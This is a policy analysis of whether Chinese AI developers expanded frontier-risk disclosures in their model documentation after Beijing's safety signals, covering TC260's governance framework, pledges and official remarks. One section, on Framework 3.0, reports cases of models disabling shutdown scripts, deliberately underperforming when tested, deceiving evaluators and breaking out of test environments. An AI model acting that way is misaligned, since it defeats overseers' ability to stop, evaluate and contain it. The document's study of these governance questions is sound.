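# Whether Chinese AI developers changed their model documentation after Beijing signalled concern about frontier AI risk

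## What model documentation is and what would count as a change

When a company releases a large AI model, it usually publishes documents the same day, including a paper on how its engineers built the model, a page of instructions and test scores, and an announcement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use such documents to report tests for severe dangers, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. China's leading developers compete with these companies largely through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Between September 2024 and autumn 2026, Chinese standards bodies, a new safety association and senior leaders, including Xi Jinping, spoke more and more openly about dangerous misuse of AI and about losing control of it. Each of these statements counts here as a signal, meaning a dated expression of official or semi-official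 concern that does not itself oblige anyone to publish anything. The question is whether the developers then wrote more about those dangers.

The hypothesis is that some Chinese developers changed their model documentation after Beijing signalled concern, though unevenly across companies and kinds of danger. Timing alone cannot show that the signals caused the changes, because over the same two years the models grew more capable, foreign governments began to test them, and China's own rules developed.

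### Four developers and what they publish

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025. The model shocked investors, and the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, began developing its Qwen models long before R1, and programmers around the world use them. Zhipu, a Beijing company also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models. Moonshot AI, another Beijing start-up, makes Kimi.

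AI developers publish up to four kinds of document with a model. The technical report is a research paper on the model's design, training and test scores, and can run to dozens of pages. The model card is a much shorter page published with the downloadable files, usually on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The launch post announces the model to customers. Some developers add a safety report, often called a "system card", which covers only risks and safeguards. Licences and usage policies are separate, since they set terms for users and need not contain any findings about the model.

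Commercial motives shape what goes into the documents. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says Chinese companies gained trust abroad by making their weights and architectures public. That gives developers a good reason to write at length about engineering, but much less reason to write about misuse.

Model cards contain little safety information across the field, not only in China. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 had some field on safety, but developers often filled it with a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content" and reported no test to support it. Qwen cards contained few safety keywords, while cards from Meta and Google contained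 more. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the cards nor the licence terms refer to it. The amount of governance information in a card varied a good deal by developer but was almost unrelated to how often the model was downloaded.

If documentation follows each developer's habits, as that last finding suggests, comparing Moonshot with Alibaba mostly shows how the two developers differ. Comparing a developer's new release with its previous one is more telling. The survey's keyword count also did not separate test results from disclaimers, and it covered only model cards, so it missed anything a developer put only in a technical report.

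### Content security and frontier risk

Chinese documents use "safety" to refer to two different subjects. One is content security, the regulatory aim of keeping illegal, politically prohibited or otherwise harmful material out of a model's output. A typical test question is a request to write a post that stirs up hatred against an ethnic group, and the model passes if it declines.

Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from highly capable AI in three areas: cyberattack, biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control, meaning that AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot readily correct or stop. A typical question about biological or chemical weapons is whether the model could guide someone with no laboratory training past the steps where an amateur would normally fail. Testers want to know what the model can do, so a refusal does not answer the question. A refusal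 is even less informative for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

The two subjects partly overlap. A regulator who forbids the promotion of terrorism will also want a model to refuse a question about nerve agents. Because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", readers cannot tell from a section heading alone which subject a developer means.

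### What Chinese rules already required

The basic rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including services that a company offers through a programming interface. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. An earlier draft would have made every provider apply to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for a security assessment before opening a service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023).

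Filing has become routine. By 31 October 2026, providers had completed it for 1,245 services, and local offices had registered another 955 applications that run on a model already on file, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), a notice on filed services. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these totals are not counts of models or companies. An application that is already online must display the model's name and filing number, which lets users know that a filing exists but not what the assessment found.

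TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, sets out what the assessment has to cover in its technical document *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), dated 29 February. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes this document as the yardstick for the assessment under the Interim Measures. The document lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including pornography, false information and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as the theft of trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The remaining two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

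A provider tests for these risks with three question banks, all of which concern content security. The main bank holds at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. The provider draws at least 1,000 of them for each of three checks, by human reviewers, by keywords and by a classifier, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of the listed risks in each check. The second bank holds questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300 or more. The third holds questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of them.

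One passage in the general provisions goes beyond it. TC260 tells providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that may deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The passage touches on all three areas of frontier risk, but it has no accompanying question bank or pass mark.

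The passage complicates any before-and-after comparison. It appeared six months before September 2024, when the period in question begins, and Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu helped draft the document. If those two companies published nothing on frontier risk that year, it was probably not because they were unaware of the subject. Moonshot and DeepSeek are not listed as drafters.

DeepSeek does appear, again with Alibaba Cloud, among the drafters of the national standard that grew out of this text, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists the same 31 risks. Its main requirements and list of risks omit the passage on malware, weapons and self-copying AI. So while officials spoke more about frontier risk, the core of the standard that supports filing covered it, if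 anything, less than before.

None of these rules requires a developer to publish a test result. Under the Interim Measures, providers must disclose a service's intended users and uses. TC260 adds the service's limitations, a summary of its models and algorithms, and the personal data it collects; a company that sells access through a programming interface must put the same information in the accompanying documentation. The company's legal representative and the responsible managers sign the assessment report, which goes to the authorities with the filing, and officials who take part in assessments must keep commercial secrets confidential. The export registration that the Ministry of Commerce introduced in October 2026 for certain AI technologies, which ChinaTalk describes, is also handled between the company and the ministry.

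China may introduce a duty to publish. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the agency was speeding up AI legislation and that developers must be open about safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*. These plans cannot explain documents that developers had already published.

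A developer that published frontier-risk results for a release before that date did more than these rules required. But a developer that published nothing may still have run tests, and may have shown the results to a regulator, so what a company writes, what it tests and how it releases a model need to be considered separately.

### The disclosure level

To make documents comparable, each release gets three disclosure levels, each from 0 to 4, for cyberattack, biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control. The levels are separate because a developer may write a good deal about one risk and ignore the others.

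| Level | What the developer has published |
|---|---|
| 0 | No safety content |
| 1 | Content safety only |
| 2 | The frontier risk by name, without test results offered as safety evidence |
| 3 | Test results for that risk, reported as safety evidence |
| 4 | A release decision tied to such a test |

To reach level 3, a document must report a test result and state how that result relates to the risk. This is a much lower bar than the one in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts. *STREAM* recommends that developers explain, among other things, which threat a test relates to, what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out, how many questions the test contains, which safeguards were active, how well humans do on it, and what the developer concludes. The lower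 bar is enough to show whether developers began to report such tests at all, but a document can meet it with a poor test. *STREAM* also advises developers to leave out details that would help an attacker and to let an independent body vouch for them, so a developer can keep its test questions secret without scoring lower on this scale.

Refusal rates are a borderline case. The rate at which a model refused questions about weapons counts as level 3 if the developer offers it as evidence of safety, although it only shows how the model behaves with its safeguards on. An overall safety score that may mix weapons questions with hundreds about insults and pornography does not count as a result for weapons.

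Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws is a selling point as well as a danger, and developers often publish cyber scores in tables that show their models beating rivals. A cyber score presented only as an achievement is recorded but does not count as level 3. For level 4, the developer must link the decision to the test in writing. A delay in publishing weights is not enough, because companies also hold weights back for commercial reasons.

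When a developer releases several documents with a model, the highest level in any of them counts. A report published months later keeps its own date, because otherwise a document published after a signal from Beijing could be mistaken for one published before it. Information counts as absent from a document only after someone has read all of it, including the appendices.

A change is a move from one level of this scale to another between two successive flagship releases by the same developer. A flagship is the developer's most capable general model at the time. A longer section on content security does not count as a change, nor does a thin card for a small model that follows a detailed report on a large one. Dates alone cannot show whether a signal caused a change that followed it.

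To illustrate the scale with an invented example, suppose a developer releases a flagship called Heron-2 with only a model card. Near the top, the developer states that it trained the model to decline illegal, violent and discriminatory requests, and that 96 per cent of the model's answers passed an internal content test. A table headed "Agent skills" lists Heron-2's score of 61 per cent on exercises in breaking into practice computer systems, in bold because two rivals scored lower. Further down, the developer reports that the model refused 97 per cent of 400 questions about toxic agents, and concludes from this that Heron-2 adds little to the danger of chemical weapons. The rest of the card covers hardware and the licence.

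| Risk area | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 1 | The attack score appears only as an achievement |
| Biological or chemical weapons | 3 | The developer offers a test result as evidence about the risk |
| Loss of control | 1 | The card has content safety and nothing on this risk |

Small additions to the documentation would raise these scores. Cyberattack would score 2 if a sentence under the skills table said that attackers could use the same abilities. It would score 3 if the developer used the 61 per cent result to argue that Heron-2 falls short of what a serious attack requires. The weapons score would rise to 4 if the developer wrote that it had withheld the weights until the chemical test was complete. If Heron-2 had also come with a long technical report, both scores of 1 would be provisional until someone had read that report in full, including the appendices.

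## The three versions of China's AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024, six months after its narrower test requirements for content. New versions followed on 15 September 2025 and 14 September 2026, each during China's annual cybersecurity week. The framework lists AI risks and recommended countermeasures, followed by guidelines for the people who build and use AI.

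A before-and-after comparison depends on what each version added. If TC260 had already warned about biological weapons in 2024, a developer that first wrote about them in late 2025 was not reacting to a new warning.

### Authorship and legal standing

TC260 issues the framework with the backing of the Cyberspace Administration of China. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs says the regulator organised the release of version 1.0 and argues that the yearly updates maintain its influence.

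The government drafted version 2.0 with professional institutions, research organisations and leading enterprises, according to Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). One of these institutions was CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response centre, which Open Legal Blog Archive's *New AI Safety Governance Framework Unveiled* (2025) names as the developer. For version 3.0, TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a technical centre under the internet regulator, and various research institutes and companies, according to the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Korean news site OhmyNews counts 26 organisations in *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary on the new version.

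Companies helped write at least the last two versions of the framework, so some developers may have known the contents before the official release date. A change in documentation a few weeks before a September release could still be related to the framework.

None of the versions is law. The law firm Haynes Boone describes version 1.0 as non-binding guidance in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads version 2.0 the same way. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun presented version 3.0's measures as recommendations when it appeared.

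### The risks TC260 named in 2024

Version 1.0 separates "inherent" risks, which come from the technology itself (for example, from poor training data or hidden software flaws), from "application" risks, which come from how people use it. TC260 sorts the application risks into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. Many of the entries have little to do with frontier risk. They include false information, discrimination, leaks of office secrets, and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips.

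However, the text covers all three areas of frontier risk. TC260 warns that AI can make cyberattacks easier by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, cracking passwords, writing malicious code and sending phishing emails. In its entry on weapons, it warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The same entry covers cyber weapons that find flaws automatically and attack a wide range of targets.

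Loss of control is the last entry under ethical risks. TC260 describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control from humans, but places all of this in the future. By September 2024, the committee had already touched on all three areas in its February requirements.

The framework's countermeasures are less thorough than its warnings. At the end of the framework, TC260 matches each risk with technical measures. It lists a mechanism to stop outsiders from tampering with the model as a measure against AI-enabled cyberattacks, but this protects the model, not the people an attacker might use it against. It recommends cutting features that people might abuse to make weapons and tracing the end use of AI systems. Elsewhere, it tells developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data.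 The only measures it lists against loss of control are emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety. It does not suggest testing whether a model can copy itself or will resist a shutdown.

TC260 presents open-weight models mainly as part of the solution. It wants AI technology available under open-source terms because an open ecosystem would make China's supply chain more diverse and stable. It comes closest to a warning in an entry on reuse, where it notes that security flaws in a foundation model, a general model that others build on, carry over into the resulting products. TC260 does not discuss how open release fits with its advice on weapons, although developers can hardly trace how the weights they publish are ultimately used.

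### What versions 2.0 and 3.0 added

Version 2.0 kept the structure of version 1.0. The main changes were finer risk classes and a set of principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview that version 2.0 also gave more attention to secondary risks, such as effects on employment and ethics (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Part of this change was regrouping, because version 1.0 already listed ethical risks and mentioned changing views of employment.

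The most relevant addition is a governance principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, which China Daily (2025) describes as a significant shift. The four principles in version 1.0 covered prudence, agile governance, coordination and international openness, but not human control of AI. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" because the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

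Wang wrote this in a commentary on the internet regulator's website, so it is closer to an official explanation than to an outside assessment. The framework already listed loss of control before 2025, as the last entry under ethical risks, and the 2025 version made it one of the document's governing principles. The Carnegie Endowment also finds growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

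TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats part of this danger as present rather than future. It now lists, among the inherent risks of models, that they may obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. It also cites cases from industry reports, without naming the models. Some models continued a task after a user had told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real systems.

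TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and casts doubt on the validity of safety tests. A good safety report with a reassuring result would therefore also explain why the developer believes the model was not hiding its abilities.

Version 1.0 covered cyberattacks by people using AI. Version 3.0 also covers attacks that no human intended. An agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps, may break rules while pursuing a legitimate goal and start an attack by itself. TC260 says that in severe cases this could cause large-scale incidents without warning.

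TC260 also became more direct about open models. It says that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It criticizes closed models for different reasons: their developers design the safeguards alone, and outsiders can hardly audit their rules. TC260 does not rank one kind above the other or, in that passage, advise developers to withhold weights.

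The preface and the principles also changed. TC260 writes that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. Version 1.0 promised timely action on threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 adds threats to human survival and development, and TC260 wants shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. In the principle on trustworthy application and loss of control, TC260 singles out runaway behaviour by agents and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control.

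The idea of grading systems by risk also goes back to 2024. In version 1.0, TC260 proposed classifying AI systems by their features, functions and uses, testing them according to their risk level, and registering those above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity. It did not define the levels or the threshold. Version 2.0 added grading principles, which Carnegie Endowment describes as a rubric for sector regulators. In version 3.0, a system's grade depends on where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. OhmyNews lists a five-grade scale among the additions in version 3.0, although the grading principles date from the year before.

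Two of these three criteria are hard for an open-weight developer to apply at release, because it does not know what the model will be used for or how many people that use will affect. A hospital using the model knows both, so it can apply the grading scheme more easily than the company writing the technical report can.

| Subject | In version 1.0 (2024) | Additions since |
|---|---|---|
| Risk groups | Inherent and application risks | A third group of secondary risks; separate entries for agents and robots in 3.0 |
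| Cyberattack | People use AI to attack more easily | 3.0: agents that begin attacks by themselves |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI helps non-experts; developers exclude sensitive training data and trace end use | None in OhmyNews' list for 3.0 |
| Loss of control | A future ethical risk | 2.0: a governing principle; 3.0: reported cases of deception and resistance to shutdown |
| Open-weight models | A way to strengthen the supply chain; flaws may spread through reuse | 2.0: more concern about abuse; 3.0: removable safeguards and copies that nobody can repair centrally |
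| Grading | Proposed, without a scale | 2.0: grading principles; 3.0: five grades |
| Control of agents | No separate measures | 3.0: an appendix on managing agents |

The list in OhmyNews is a commentator's selection, so it is weak evidence that TC260 did not change the wording on weapons. But the basic warning, including the point about non-experts, certainly dates from 2024 or earlier.

The appendix on agents contains the most concrete of the new countermeasures. As OhmyNews describes it, an organisation should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, require human approval for high-risk operations, and withdraw an agent's credentials when it is no longer used. These are internal safeguards, mostly for whoever runs the agent, so an organisation could adopt all of them without their appearing in the model's documentation.

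### What a developer is supposed to do

Version 1.0 has separate guidelines for developers and for service providers. A company that trains a model and also runs a chatbot on it should follow both sets. The table lists the advice on testing, reporting or disclosure.

| Advice in version 1.0 | Who should follow it | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Test safety regularly, with defined aims, scope and varied test data | Developers | Nobody named |
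| Write detailed test reports and propose improvements | Developers | Nobody named |
| Check how well a product withstands outside interference; give its scope, precautions and prohibited uses | Developers | Service providers and users |
| "Properly disclose" a product's principles, capacities, uses and safety risks | Developers, providers and users | Nobody named |
| Publicise capabilities, limitations, intended users and uses | Service providers | The public |
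| Report safety incidents and vulnerabilities promptly | Service providers | The authorities |

In version 1.0, TC260 asks for disclosure and says developers should write detailed test reports, but it does not tell them to publish those reports or send them to a regulator. Service providers have a duty to inform the authorities when there is an incident or a vulnerability.

The advice to disclose safety risks comes closest to what this comparison measures. A developer could follow it by writing that its model might help an attacker. That would reach level 2 on the disclosure scale, while level 3 requires the developer to report a test. TC260 matches risks to measures, and it lists this advice against the risk that someone exploits defects and backdoors in an AI system, but not against weapons or loss of control. Its advice to test is just as general, because it lets the developer choose the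 "safety and security dimensions" of each test. A company could test only for insults, pornography and political content and still claim to have followed it.

Publication is not prominent among the later changes either. According to SESEC, the main changes in version 2.0 are finer risk classes and the grading principles, neither of which is a duty to publish. People close to the drafting explained version 3.0 in a state television report, carried by 央广网 as *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). According to the report, companies should build safety requirements into every step from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system that combines self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. Such a system shares results among the company, the tester and the regulator, but does not require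 that customers or outside researchers see them.

In the same report, Tang Ning, from an alliance of Chinese cybersecurity companies, proposed that industry bodies circulate collections of cases and incident notices to user organisations and security vendors. Nobody in the report mentioned publishing a model's test results. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's technical centre, said regular professional testing was still lacking for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. If officials consider even these tests incomplete, Chinese developers may not have had finished frontier-risk results to withhold.

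These interviews cannot show whether version 3.0's detailed guidelines for developers go further. This makes no difference for most of the period, because version 3.0 appeared on 14 September 2026 and could have influenced what developers published earlier only if they knew of it from the drafting.

Version 1.0 did not include a request to publish test results, so there is less reason to expect that documents would change after September 2024. A company could have followed all the advice on testing without changing its model card, so an unchanged card is poor evidence that the company ignored TC260. If a company did begin to publish results for weapons or loss of control, it went beyond the requests in version 1.0, and something else must explain the decision.

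### A toolbox, or a change of direction

TC260's framework can be read as a long list of dangers and remedies from which regulators can later make rules and companies can take what suits them. The breadth of the list supports this reading. OhmyNews says the American debate concentrates on the capabilities of the most powerful models, while the Chinese list also covers ideological security, personalised feeds that narrow what people see, the loss of cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions. A developer wanting to show it had taken the framework seriously could write about almost any of these topics and leave out weapons.

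TC260 also gives no sign of wanting to slow the industry. Version 3.0 makes innovation the first priority and promotes regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can try new products and regulators tolerate some mistakes.

Wen acknowledged that version 3.0 is not mandatory, but said regulators could use it to measure companies, so companies had better meet it first. He added that following it would earn the trust of consumers and users. Companies can satisfy a regulator privately, but the prospect of earning customers' trust gives them a reason to publish their safeguards, since customers have to know about them first.

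The other reading is that the framework shows real movement on frontier risk. Wang Yingchun's "major leap" is the most enthusiastic version of this reading. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* is more measured. It explains that Chinese policymakers generally see AI as a powerful technology they can govern, but consider an escape from human oversight serious enough to plan for. Brian Tse, head of the AI safety group Concordia AI, said that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and prioritise them differently.

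The texts support this second reading for loss of control. If TC260 had only wanted a complete list, it could have left the 2024 entry where it was. Instead it added a principle in 2025, and by 2026 it was describing how particular models had behaved. Its treatment of cyberattacks also shifted, from human attackers to agents that act by themselves. These changes are evidence of what TC260 worries about, but the toolbox reading is still right about what companies must do.

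The framework's advice can later become law. OhmyNews describes the framework feeding into national standards, then into rules for each industry, and finally into how companies grade their own systems. These steps are not automatic, and the national standard on generative AI services that took effect in November 2025, less than two months after version 2.0, left frontier risk out of its main requirements. Agents may be treated differently, since China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for their safety, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

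If the framework influenced what developers wrote, the clearest sign should be a change in how they discussed loss of control after September 2025, when TC260 made preventing it a principle. Changes in how they discussed biological and chemical weapons would be weaker evidence of version 2.0's influence, because developers had known of the warning about those weapons for at least a year.

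## The safety association, the company pledge and leaders' remarks

Chinese developers heard warnings not only from TC260 but also from a new safety association, an industry alliance and the country's leaders. The leaders' remarks were mostly vague, and the association had no power over companies. Only the alliance, in a pledge it asked developers to sign, told them to use the documents that accompany a model to inform the public about risks.

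### An association that speaks for China abroad

The British and American governments announced the first AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, in November 2023. A year later an international network of such institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco, and China was not among the ten initial members. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) attributes this at least partly to the lack of a Chinese institute.

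CnAISDA's founders called it China's counterpart to the foreign institutes when they presented it on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It is a coalition of eight existing institutions: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and two think tanks under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot are not members.

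The association's main job is to represent China in talks with foreign institutes. Its website was only in English, and its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, drew on dozens of interviews and found no sign of dedicated staff, research teams or a budget. An October 2025 article based on the same research, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, still reported no staff or budget. By comparison, the British institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

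CnAISDA does not test models either, although some of its members do. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks in July 2025, along with a technical report on tests of 18 advanced models. The tests covered dangers including cyberattack, biological and chemical misuse, deception and self-replication. Chinese developers therefore had a domestic example of how to report such tests, but they were not required to follow it.

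The association has official support. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and its best-known advocate, said at the start that the government backed it. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, became the first official to confirm this publicly. Singer and colleagues think the government mainly wanted a seat in international discussions, although they believe the experts involved are sincerely worried about catastrophe.

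The paper that CnAISDA presented in Paris supports that view of the experts. It calls for agreed thresholds that would give early warning when an AI system might cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival, and for the means to stop dangerous models from spreading and running. It addresses these proposals to governments, safety institutes and scientists around the world, and gives Chinese companies no particular task. Fu wrote that open-weight models may be easier to misuse but that their transparency makes problems easier to find, so a developer could hardly take her remarks as advice to withhold weights.

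CnAISDA may also have lost its main role. Geopolitechs expected a new world AI organisation to replace it as China's main vehicle for international work on AI safety. China proposed that organisation in July 2025 and launched it in Shanghai a year later. If CnAISDA influenced the four developers at all, it probably did so through one of its members, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which runs the company pledge.

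### The pledge of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, seventeen companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance works closely with CAICT, one of the two ministry think tanks in CnAISDA. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu are among the signatories, but Moonshot is not. One English translation renders DeepSeek's company name as "DeepQuest".

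The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be more transparent and research new risks. The first commitment also requires companies to take "appropriate" safety measures for open models, but the text does not define "appropriate".

Under the testing clause, companies have specialists attack each model (red teaming) before releasing or updating it. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The list does not include cyberattacks or weapons, and the companies did not promise to publish the test results.

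Under the transparency clause, a company should use "model documentation, service agreements, or others" to tell the public about its safety measures, the model's capabilities and limitations, and potential risks. This is the most direct request for documentation in any of the early signals, but a company could claim to have met it just by adding a warning about wrong answers to its service agreement, without changing the model card. That company would score no higher than level 1 on the disclosure scale.

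Only the sixth commitment covers frontier risk. In it, companies promised to assess risks in new applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and to share their research findings with the public. Even this commitment lists loss of control alongside bias and discrimination.

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the pledge with the one that sixteen companies, including Zhipu, made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The two share some wording, and Singer thinks the Chinese text drew directly on the earlier one. But the Seoul signatories also promised to define red lines, meaning levels of risk that a model must not cross, and to decide in advance what they would do if a model crossed one. The Chinese pledge has no red lines, and Singer suggests this is because Beijing wanted to avoid looking too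 strict while it was relying on AI for economic growth.

The pledge is voluntary, but the companies had reason to take it seriously. Singer notes that the alliance drew up a similar pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that its recommendations later contributed to China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. CAICT then asked signatories to the new pledge to describe their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025 and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both of which concern severe risks, as models. This request dealt more directly with frontier risk than anything in the pledge, but the companies were to send their answers to CAICT.

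In July 2025 CAICT and the alliance opened a website that gave the public only short summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found the summaries generic and could learn little from them about what any one company did. They are therefore poor evidence of whether DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu had tested for frontier risk.

The same month, CAICT and other members of CnAISDA released a revised pledge, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The testing and transparency clauses did not change in substance. The sixth commitment now covers the abuse of AI in high-risk situations, without specifying which abuse or which situations. The phrase about uncontrollable elements is gone, so companies promised slightly less about loss of control than they had seven months earlier. A new seventh commitment concerns international cooperation. CAICT said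 it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing to put the pledge into practice.

Five more companies had joined by then, but Moonshot was not among them. DeepSeek's status is less clear. AI Frontiers says it was absent from the second round of commitments, while Concordia AI describes the newcomers as joining the original seventeen. Both accounts could be true if the first signatories did not have to sign again, so DeepSeek's absence does not show that it had withdrawn.

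### Leaders' remarks, from the Third Plenum to the Shanghai speech

The Communist Party's leadership raised AI safety before the pledge and TC260's framework. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a party meeting that set economic and social goals for the next five years, called for an AI safety supervision and regulation system. The plenum's decision listed this goal among public safety matters such as pandemics and cybersecurity, but did not specify the AI risks. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official in Jiangsu province then called in the *People's Daily* for research on "frontier safety technology", but he did not speak for the leadership.

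Ding Xuexiang, executive vice premier and one of the party's top seven leaders, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. He called unchecked international competition in AI a "grey rhino", the usual Chinese term for a likely danger that people neglect, and compared safety to the brakes a driver needs before speeding up on a motorway. Concordia AI considers the term significant because officials rarely use it and because its use in finance has tended to coincide with government action. Ding was warning about rivalry between countries, not about what a particular model might do or help someone do.

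In February 2025 the government added AI to the risks that officials must monitor under its national emergency plan. Three days later the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials, held a study session on public safety that covered AI alongside natural disasters, food and drugs. At these sessions the Politburo hears from an expert and Xi speaks. In April it held a session on AI alone, its second ever on the subject. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

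The expert at the April session was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Three months later he said publicly that AI that directs its own training could develop in ways humans can neither predict nor control. He may have told the Politburo the same, but the summary does not confirm it.

Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. He said that the risks of AI were attracting wide attention and that humanity should always control the technology. According to Concordia AI, whose staff were in the room, his main messages were close to those of his speech the year before. He discussed some of these topics at greater length in the full text, which the government did not publish. At another session, Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

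The central government was slower to put this danger in writing. Its arms control white paper of 27 November 2025 described the risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses as increasingly prominent. In *AI Safety in China #24*, Concordia AI says it believes this was the first central government policy document to highlight that combination. The white paper's sections on biological weapons and cyberspace do not discuss dangers from AI.

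Xi spoke about loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026, while discussing future technologies in general. In May the internet regulator, the state planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. CNA reports that developers must get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. This report still treats the policy as a signal because these duties concern developers' ability to control agents, not what they publish about their models.

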